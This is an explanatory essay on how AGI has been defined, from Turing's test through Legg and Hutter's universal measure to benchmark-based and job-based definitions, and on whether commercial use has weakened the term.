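# Has Commerce Diluted the Definition of AGI? Benchmark-Based and Task-Based Definitions Compared

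## What did AGI mean before companies adopted the term?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can handle many different kinds of problems, roughly as a person can. Researchers have never agreed on a much more exact definition. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind now name AGI as their goal, raise money on the prospect of it, and publish their own definitions. Critics say commerce has diluted the term by setting a lower standard, narrowing the scope, dropping a condition, or leaving the wording vague. Their criticism depends on an earlier meaning, which has to come from a small number of texts written between 1950 and 2007, and those texts agree with each other less than the criticism requires.

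### Breadth, level and what a definition has to fix

Narrow AI, the opposite of general AI, is software for a single kind of task. Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the book that spread the term AGI, gives chess-playing, medical diagnosis and algebra as examples, and classes the vast bulk of the field's work as narrow. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division but can do nothing outside arithmetic. The same chapter notes that a person standing in for a calculator would take unreasonably long to answer. A system can have a high level (how well it does something) with almost no breadth (how many things it can do), or the reverse.

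The number of tasks a system can do doesn't fully capture its breadth either. Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate this in *Universal Intelligence* with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. A thousand such machines, each built for a different game, would have many skills between them, but each skill would fail if the rules of its game changed. Breadth is also a matter of degree. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel concedes that no real-world system will ever be totally general, though some will be more general than others.

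Researchers usually compare systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, such as 500 mathematics problems with one point for each answer that matches the key. Because the items and the rule stay the same, different systems can take the same test. People can take it too, and their scores serve as the human baseline. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns that a machine that does well on a human exam cannot necessarily do what a person with the same score can do.

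A definition of AGI that is meant to give a verdict on a real system therefore has to fix four things:

- what it measures, which might be exam answers, paid work or speed of learning;
- which humans it uses for comparison, since a random adult and the best specialist in a field set very different marks;
- where the threshold lies, meaning the score or share of work at which the system counts as AGI;
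- under what conditions the system performs: whether it works alone or a person steers it, which tools it may use, and how much time and money it may spend.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, makes these choices unusually explicit. It proposes to measure ten mental faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition, and to compare machines with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. It sets no single threshold but discusses several, including scores above the sample's median, or at its 99th percentile, in all ten faculties. People and machines get the same instructions and the same access to tools, and the test covers the whole system, including its harness (the software around a model that supplies memory, tools and instructions). The paper acknowledges the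 drawback that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, rather as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

Small changes to any of these choices can affect whether a system counts as AGI. A system at the 70th percentile of adults in every faculty meets a median threshold but not a 99th-percentile one. If the comparison sample is professors instead of adults in general, the same system may fall below the median too.

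### From Turing's game to a book title

Turing (1950) made the best-known early attempt at a definition in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. He argued that settling the meaning of "think" by studying how people use the word would turn the matter into an opinion poll, which he called absurd. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The interrogator tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before.

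Turing's test is a surprisingly complete definition. It specifies a task (written conversation on whatever the interrogator chooses to ask), a human comparison (the man whose place the machine takes), a threshold (that man's own rate of success) and conditions (a separate room and typed answers). Its weak point is the task. Legg and Hutter review the common complaint that the test measures humanness, since a machine would have to feign slow arithmetic and make typing errors to pass. They add that the result varies with the judges. Pennachin and Goertzel regard a pass as sufficient for general intelligence but not necessary. Some philosophers deny that it is even sufficient, since a machine with an impossibly large table of stored answers could in principle pass while understanding nothing. If that objection holds, it applies to every test based only on behaviour, including all the benchmarks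 in use today.

"Strong AI" was for a while the usual name for broad human-level machine ability, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil used it in roughly that sense. In philosophy, however, the term was John Searle's name for a thesis he attacked, that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

Most AI researchers had stopped working towards general intelligence before the term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, "grease a car, play office politics" and tell jokes. According to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that Wang (2007) still updates, mainstream AI turned to special-purpose programs over the next two decades, partly because the general problem had proved so hard.

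The first known use of the phrase is in a paper about war, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which considered what would happen if rival states acquired self-replicating factories and advanced AI at about the same time. Gubrud defined the term as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The systems need not be conscious or have any other competence that their application does not require. What mattered to Gubrud was whether they could replace human brains in work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

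The earliest definition already contains a practical clause about work. Gubrud was concerned with military production, and no AI company stood to gain from his wording, but the clause resembles Nils Nilsson's later employment test and the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which both refer to the jobs people do. It also sets a fairly demanding standard, since the human who would otherwise fly the aircraft is a trained pilot. The clause about the brain's complexity and speed is odder because it describes the machinery rather than what it can do. Taken literally, it would exclude a modest computer that ran a whole factory well. The wording varies even among specialists. Burnell and colleagues quote the definition without the words "industrial or military", so their version covers operations of any kind.

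Gubrud's phrase did not catch on, and the people who later made it popular had not heard of his use of it. Around 2001 or 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were building an AI system and editing a collection of chapters by researchers with similar ambitions. Their working title was "Real AI". In the MIRI interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalls thinking this title was too edgy, since narrow AI is also real AI in its way. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the name, but he passed over "strong AI" partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built systems like Deep Blue. The working title and the new one seem to have overlapped, since *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky,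 2002), a chapter written for the collection, gives the forthcoming book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. Springer published the hardcover in November 2006 with a 2007 copyright date.

Later histories quote the definition in the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, where Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) offer it "loosely speaking" and admit that general intelligence is not a fully well-defined term. They write that an AGI has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that it did not know about when it was created. This definition depends mostly on autonomy and learning, so a program that never learned anything beyond its built-in skills would not qualify, however many it had. The opening chapter takes autonomy further,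 describing a program that controls itself "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings", a condition that Gubrud had explicitly said was unnecessary and that few later definitions kept.

The editors deliberately left people out of the preface's definition. They preferred "general" to "human-level" because human ability varies so much from task to task that nobody could say what the human level would be for a machine designed very differently. They had already raised much of what is now debated about jagged profiles, where a system is far above people in some areas and below them in others.

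The name was also part of a dispute within the field over its goals. Mitchell describes it as an attempt to win researchers back to the original goal after projects like Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative, because it implied that some researchers were pursuing the real thing while others wasted their time on narrow problems, some of which later proved very useful. Both descriptions can be true. The term helped a small group of academics and independent researchers promote their work well before it helped any large company do so, and it is hard to find a time when "AGI" was a purely neutral technical label.

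The group held a workshop in 2006 with about 40 participants, began regular conferences in 2008 and launched a journal in 2009. Company founders soon began using the term too. According to a profile on the Society of Petroleum Engineers website, Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder at DeepMind, said on a San Francisco stage in August 2010 that he meant to build "AGI".

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

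Legg also tried to replace loose wording with an equation. He and Marcus Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that statement mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and with a reward, a number that tells the agent how well it is doing. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess. The goal needs no separate description, because the environment's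 rewards define it. The measure is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π (pi) is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence, a single number. μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The weight, 2 to the power of minus K(μ), halves with every extra bit of program. The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight and adds up the results, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones.

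Suppose, with invented figures, that only two environments exist. A simple guessing game has a complexity of 2 bits and so a weight of 1/4, and a chess-like game has a complexity of 10 bits and so a weight of 1/1,024. A specialist gets no reward in the guessing game and the full reward of 1 in the chess-like game, for a total of 0 + 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A generalist gets 0.6 in the guessing game and 0.1 in the chess-like game, for a total of 0.15 + 0.0001, or about 0.15. The generalist scores roughly 150 times as high, despite being much worse at the chess-like game. For the same reason, Deep Blue scores very low on the full measure, below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward in the past.

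In the toy example, an agent that mastered the guessing game and could do nothing else would score 0.25 and beat the generalist. This is because the formula gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can describe. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They argue that an intelligent agent reasons this way, so a fair test should, on average, reward it for doing so. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That doubt seems reasonable, because the environments that matter to people, such as a hospital ward or a lawsuit, may not be the ones with short descriptions. The length of the shortest program also depends on which computer is assumed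 to run it, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge, and a different choice can change which of two agents ranks higher.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Finding an environment's K requires ruling out every shorter program that might describe it, but some of those programs never stop running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones. The sum also runs over infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that longer calculations approach the true value but never give it exactly, and they set out to build a workable approximation. Legg and Hutter had already sketched one that generates environments at random, tests the agent in each, and weights the scores by program length.

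They did not see this as a defect in the definition, and compared the problem to defining randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular list of statistical tests, someone could construct an obviously patterned sequence that passed them all, and the definition would be worthless. They argued that it is better to define the ideal cleanly and then look for better tests, "not to redefine what it is that we are testing for". The same argument applies to any definition of AGI that names a fixed set of benchmarks, since a developer can build a system specifically to do well on those benchmarks.

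The drawback is that the measure has no threshold or human baseline, so it can't be used to tell when AGI has arrived. Legg and Hutter even wonder whether people would score very well, because much of the brain is specialised for handling the human senses.

### Where the early definitions agree and where they part

| Definition | What it measures | Human comparison | Threshold | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
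| Turing, 1950 | Written conversation | The man whose part the machine takes | Interrogator errs as often as before | Separate room, typed answers |
| Gubrud, 1997 | General knowledge and use in industry and war | The brain, and whoever would otherwise do the job | "Essentially any phase" of operations | Replaces the human; consciousness not needed |
| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | Varied complex problems, including new ones | None | "Reasonable degree", "variety" | Autonomy, self-understanding |
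| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Reward across all computable environments | None | None | No limit on computing resources |

All four definitions require breadth, although Turing's does so only indirectly, by letting the interrogator change the subject. All four also require the machine to work without a person steering it. The three later definitions require learning: Gubrud's systems acquire knowledge, Goertzel and Pennachin's learn to solve unfamiliar problems, and Legg and Hutter's agent starts out ignorant of its environment and loses reward until it learns. All four judge a system mostly by what it does. Pennachin and Goertzel state this as a principle, that intelligence is about "what, not how", which is hard to reconcile with the self-understanding in their preface.

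Researchers never agreed on whether to define AGI by comparison with humans, so companies had no common position to dilute. Gubrud measured machines against human workers, while Goertzel and Pennachin thought "human level" was too ill-defined to use. Wang distinguishes several meanings of "general" that are still in use, including the ability to solve every problem humans can solve, to solve every computable problem, and to at least attempt any problem the system can represent. A large language model might come close to meeting the first definition but be a poor candidate under the others.

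Early accounts also differ on physical work. Gubrud explicitly includes it, with mines and aircraft among his examples, while Turing's test involves only typed conversation. Mitchell says that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became clear that machines would go on struggling to handle objects. That change narrowed the definitions, and the cause she gives is technical.

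The founders disagreed openly about whether a definition of intelligence should consider computing resources. Pei Wang, who contributed to the 2007 book and wrote the online introduction, defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. By that standard AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible Υ by using unlimited computation, is not intelligent at all. Legg and Hutter replied that nobody judges intelligence by the resources it consumes. A rat with human-level abilities, they argued, would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Pennachin and Goertzel proposed a separate term, "efficient intelligence". On an imaginary IQ test for computers, a program that scores 500 with 5,000 machines is more intelligent than one that scores 100 with a single machine, but its intelligence is less efficient.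 François Chollet's 2019 definition later took up the related question of how much experience a system needs to learn a skill.

None of the three definitions that followed Turing's gave a threshold that an outsider could check. "Reasonable", "variety" and "essentially any" leave the decision to whoever is judging, and Υ has no cut-off. This complicates any later accusation of dilution, because a definition can become less demanding and more precise at the same time. A company that declared a system AGI once it could do 51 percent of office jobs would be asking for less than Gubrud did, but critics could check whether the system had reached that figure.

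## How does a definition based on beating people across benchmarks work?

A benchmark-based definition calls a system AGI when it matches or beats a specified group of people on tests across many domains. It promises what most of the early definitions lacked, a mark that an outsider could check. Arriving at that mark takes five steps:

1. Choose the domains, meaning the broad abilities that count, such as memory, reasoning or vision.
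2. Choose tests for each domain.
3. Give the same tests to people, to get a human baseline.
4. Combine the scores within each domain and, if a single number is wanted, across domains.
5. Set the threshold.

Each of the five steps can be done in more than one way. For instance, a memory test could involve recalling a list after ten seconds or a conversation after a week, and a chatbot that is perfect at one may be hopeless at the other. The three best-developed proposals, two from Google DeepMind and one from a large group led by the Center for AI Safety, each leave at least one step unfinished.

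### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions and replaces a single threshold for AGI with a grid. One axis is generality, the range of tasks a system can do. The other is performance, how well it does them compared with people. To count as AGI, a system must do cognitive tasks and have "metacognitive" abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical skills would add to its generality but aren't required.

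| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
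| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

A system at the 50th percentile does at least as well as half of the comparison group, which is made up of adults who already have the relevant skill. The group therefore changes from task to task. For English writing, it would be adults who are literate and fluent in English. Todd defends this choice in *Do we already have AGI?*, arguing that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting because employers mostly hire people who specialise in the job.

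"Skilled" covers a wide range of difficulty, though. An ordinary graduate might well beat half the comparison group at writing English, but for drafting a patent claim the group shrinks to patent attorneys. If the test had several hundred tasks that specific, no person would reach the Competent level on most of them, and a single system would have to match specialists in many different fields. Morris and colleagues did not say how finely to divide the tasks, so their 50th percentile could be either a modest standard or an extremely demanding one.

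They also left open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100 percent, because individual people fail at many tasks and are still generally intelligent. They called for a "living benchmark", to which testers would keep adding tasks. Finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't would refute a claim that the system had reached a given level. Showing that any remaining failures were too odd to matter in practice would support the claim but not quite prove it.

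The generality axis is cruder than the performance axis because it has only two categories, "narrow" and "general". A system competent at a third of all cognitive tasks doesn't fit well in either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected to this division in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and proposed five levels of generality instead.

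The names of the levels have also caused confusion. ChatGPT counted as "Emerging AGI" in 2023, so on a literal reading a form of AGI already existed. Yet *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the paper rated it "Competent" narrow AI and not AGI at any level. A critic could fairly object that applying the term to systems barely better than an unskilled person dilutes it. But Morris and colleagues also wrote that Competent AGI, which no public system had reached, best matches what most earlier writers meant by AGI, and they placed the standard in OpenAI's Charter two levels higher, at Exceptional. According to Todd, the paper's 2025 update still rated current systems as Emerging.

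### Ten domains at 10 percent each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, supplied the list of tasks that the grid lacked. They define AGI as AI that matches or surpasses a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills. Their domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists built by applying factor analysis to a century of test results. Factor analysis finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly, and psychologists treat each group as a sign of an underlying ability. One standard version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and built ten domains from the rest.

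Each domain contributes up to 10 percentage points to an "AGI Score", and a score of 100 percent means AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
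| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
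| Speed | Copy a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Both models had abundant knowledge but scored zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because the model has to relearn the context in every interaction. Developers work around the gap by feeding long documents into the model's working memory or by attaching a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the weakness and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

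Burnell and colleagues would score the workarounds differently. They test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and measure how well it keeps track of information over time, staying deliberately neutral about the mechanism. If a harness writes notes to a file and retrieves the right one a week later, the system could earn a good memory score from them, while Hendrycks and colleagues would suspect a contortion. This disagreement may matter more than any of the percentages for current products, which increasingly come with such harnesses.

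The weights are also debatable. Planning is worth 1 point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues present their equal weighting of the domains as one of many reasonable schemes. They leave the grading to human judgement, and specify tasks with examples instead of a fixed set of questions. This lets graders use the best tests available at the time, but two graders can give the same system different totals.

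The larger gap is in the human comparison, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not give their tasks to a sample of well-educated adults. They explain that 100 percent stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is a higher standard than having a college degree. The well-educated adult is therefore partly an ideal, and nobody knows what a typical graduate would score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) still rates this kind of definition highly for naming its reference group precisely.

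When Hendrycks and colleagues published the paper in October 2025, they found that the best systems clearly fell short of AGI and thought a score of 100 percent was unlikely within a year. In August 2026 their project page still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Earlier that year, Todd expected GPT-5.4 with a good harness to do better, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100 percent in every domain. By November, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, on a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick still found the model's profile jagged, though no longer because of simple errors. This is a user's judgement and can't be converted into an AGI Score, but it suggests that 57 percent is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

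### What an average hides

GPT-5's total is in effect an average of ten domain scores, so high scores in some domains can make up for low scores in others. For example, a hypothetical system that scores 100 out of 100 in eight domains, 50 in the ninth and 0 in the tenth would average 85, the same as one that scores 85 in all ten.

Other ways of combining the same scores distinguish the two systems. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the product zero, so the uneven system gets 0, while the even one still gets 85. Using the lowest score gives the same results.

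Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the average with a measure that covers a range of such methods. They all belong to one family:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here n is the number of domains, s is the score in each, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher on weak scores, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum score. At p = ½ the formula averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. The uneven system's roots are eight 10s, one 7.07 and one 0, which average 8.71. Its score is therefore about 76, compared with an ordinary average of 85.

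Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 drops from 58 percent to 24, and GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7. The 58 is Fourati's figure for GPT-5's plain average, one point above the published total. The uneven system would get about 35. Fourati also shows that raising GPT-5's score in its weakest domain, memory storage, from 0 to 30 out of 100 would add only 3 points to the plain average but would raise the new measure substantially.

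The new measure is also partly arbitrary. A single zero would reduce the overall score to zero at p = 0 and below, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. The choice of number greatly affects the result. If the uneven system's 0 becomes 0.0001, its geometric mean is about 23, and if it becomes 1, the geometric mean is about 59. Yet no memory test could distinguish a true score of 0.0001 from one of 1. Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24 percent is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, but percentages on unrelated scales can easily agree by chance.

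The case for penalising imbalance is that human abilities depend on one another, and that in people an extreme weakness usually goes with wider impairment. A deaf adult is one obvious exception. They would score close to zero on much of auditory processing, so a minimum or geometric mean would put their general intelligence close to zero too. Any rule that lets a low score in one domain drag down the overall score this far needs a separate argument that the domain is essential, and that argument is fairly convincing for memory but much less so for hearing.

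*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses the worst result in each family of abilities instead of a total, and sets a minimum for every family at each level. If the minimum were 80 for every family, the system with even scores would pass and the one with uneven scores would fail. Its "AGI" level also requires sustained self-improvement, which most people would struggle to demonstrate.

None of this affects Hendrycks and colleagues' verdict as long as the threshold stays at 100 percent, because ten scores can average 100 only if every one of them is 100. It matters when someone reads 57 percent as "more than halfway to AGI" or declares success at 90. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against this because a system could score 90 percent with no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total.

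### Profiles against a measured sample

In DeepMind's March 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues say that existing AGI benchmarks, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance, and they try to fix this. Eight of their ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones. They exclude speed, which is a tenth of the AGI Score, from the faculties and would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

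For each faculty, testers would work out what percentage of the human sample the system outperforms. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. A system below the median in even one faculty "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". A system above the median in all ten should do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile in every faculty can match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

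The paper proposes a way to measure AI systems but does not rate any real one. Its three profiles describe hypothetical systems, and many of the tests did not exist when it was published. Alongside the paper, Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 public contest to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They also concede that researchers have not yet shown how a weakness in a given faculty affects performance in real work.

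### How many people would pass?

By definition, half of the sample is above the median in any one faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, so that doing well in one gave no clue about the others, the share of people above the median in all ten would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1{,}024}$$

or about one person in a thousand. The true share is larger, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Suppose that every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means perfect agreement, and that scores followed the usual bell curve. The share would then be 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. Only with perfect correlation would it reach one half. At the 99th percentile, independence would give one person in 100 billion billion, and even strong correlations would leave very few.

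So most educated adults would fail the median threshold and, by the wording quoted above, show significant cognitive weaknesses. Critics of strict definitions find this absurd. They argue that people are the standard example of general intelligence, so a test of it that most people fail must be measuring something else.

The usual reply is that the threshold is meant to support the claim that a machine can stand in for an ordinary person on any problem, not to decide who has general intelligence. People with poor memories can choose work that suits them or rely on colleagues. A company that sells one system to millions of users for every purpose can't count on either, and any gap in the system will affect all of them.

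This is a good reason to require a strict test before giving a system people's work, but a weaker reason to require one before calling the system "human-level". A system slightly below the median in one faculty and far above it in the other nine would fail, even though most of the sample would have a worse profile. A less strict rule could still catch the gaps that matter. For example, a rule that only required scoring above the bottom 5 percent in every faculty would still fail a system that remembered nothing from one day to the next. About 60 percent of people would pass it if the abilities were independent (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), and more would pass if they were correlated.

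The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is open to a similar objection, since few people have mastered everything on their list. But it does rule out comparing a machine with the combined knowledge of all educated people. The Levels of AGI grid comes close to making that comparison if its tasks are specialised enough.

### Any list of tests

The loosest version of this definition requires AI to pass human tests and leaves nearly everything else open. At a Stanford economic forum in 2024, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, answered a question about how long it would take to build computers that think like people. Nellis (2024), in *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests within five years*, a Reuters report of 3 March, wrote that AGI could "by some definitions" arrive in as little as five years. The definition was passing human tests. According to iTnews Asia's *Nvidia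 CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years*, Huang imagined a list of "every single test that you can possibly imagine" and guessed that AI would do well on all of them within five years.

Later that month, at Nvidia's developer conference, Huang suggested a threshold. Gülen (2024), in *NVIDIA’s Huang outlines the path to AGI, points 5 years away*, quotes a description of software that does very well on a set of tests, "or maybe 8% better than most people". TechSpot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says some form of artificial general intelligence* gives bar exams, logic puzzles, economics tests and pre-med exams as the kinds of test he meant. Digital Watch's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI hallucinations are solvable* describes a system that outperforms "almost any human being", which is a much higher standard than beating most people by 8 percent.

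Even the quoted version is hard to apply. Eight percent could mean eight more marks out of a hundred, or a score 1.08 times as high. Beating most people on a bar exam is much easier than beating most lawyers, because most people have never studied law. And all the tests mentioned are written exams, which are almost no help in judging whether a system can remember last week or finish a long project. GPT-5's profile, for example, has full marks for mathematics but none for memory storage.

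In fairness, Huang knew that his prediction was conditional. SIEPR, the Stanford institute that hosted the forum, reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2024) that he was unsure whether passing every test would mean that AI could mimic the human mind, and thought people first had to agree on a "definition of success". His 2024 prediction at least promised a list of tests. When he said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, he specified no definition, test or threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes.

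### Leaked questions, selected tests and weak baselines

A benchmark-based definition is only as reliable as its scores, however strict its threshold. Scores can be inflated by contamination, when a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. A high score may then reflect memorized answers. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes "juice" their numbers this way, and advise testers to rephrase the questions or write similar new ones. If the score falls sharply, the original result was probably inflated. Burnell and colleagues prefer private questions that developers have never seen, with an independent third party auditing both the tests and the results. But outsiders can't check private questions for errors and have to trust the auditor. The questions also become less secret once they are used, because a tester who runs the exam on a company's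 servers sends the company the questions.

Test selection can push a score in either direction. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the organisers first tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model could answer. When the exam was released in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent and OpenAI's o1 about 8 percent. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports a best score of 48.4 percent by 12 February 2026. The early scores were low partly because of how the questions were selected, so they were a poor measure of how far AI was behind people in general. A company that advertises only the tests its model passes creates the opposite bias, and Huang's open-ended list would allow this.

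Several of the proposals would limit this freedom. Morris and colleagues would let testers add tasks after a system is finished, and Burnell and colleagues want each faculty tested in several formats, so that skill at multiple-choice questions isn't mistaken for reasoning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that although psychologists didn't develop CHC theory to reach a verdict on AI, whoever adapts the tests to machines, weights them and certifies the result is making new choices and should publish them. Publishing the choices would let critics recalculate the score with different ones, though it wouldn't make the original choices correct.

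Human baselines are often the weakest part of such a definition. Live Science puts human experts at around 90 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, but no individual is an expert in 100 subjects, so the figure presumably combines many people who each answered questions in their own field. A machine that scored 80 percent would be below this combined figure but far above any actual person. The single sample of adults that Burnell and colleagues propose would avoid this problem, provided that people and machine work under the same conditions, including access to the same tools. If the system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures its memory, and people without a search engine are no longer a fair comparison.

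Even a careful sample gives an imprecise estimate of the 99th percentile. In a sample of 1,000 adults, only about ten people score above it, so the estimate depends on a handful of scores. Testing a different 1,000 adults could shift it noticeably but would barely change the median.

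## How does a definition based on economically important tasks work?

A task-based definition calls a system AGI when it can do a stated share of economically important work. To find out whether a machine could replace a paralegal, evaluators give it a paralegal's work. A benchmark-based definition leaves job performance uncertain, because nobody has yet shown how a score for memory or reasoning translates into it. But work has no natural unit, so the share a system can do depends on whether one counts tasks, jobs, hours or wages. A system can do most of the work by one count and a small part of it by another.

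### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, gave the idea its best-known academic form in his 2005 article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" He wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do. In a passage reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, he proposed measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could perform acceptably, even if they didn't outperform people.

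Nilsson took his examples from a public list of job classifications. The 22 in the passage include financial examiner, computer programmer and marriage counsellor, but also roofer's helper, dishwasher and home health aide, and at least eight are mostly manual. He expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard, and answered that humans do all of these jobs.

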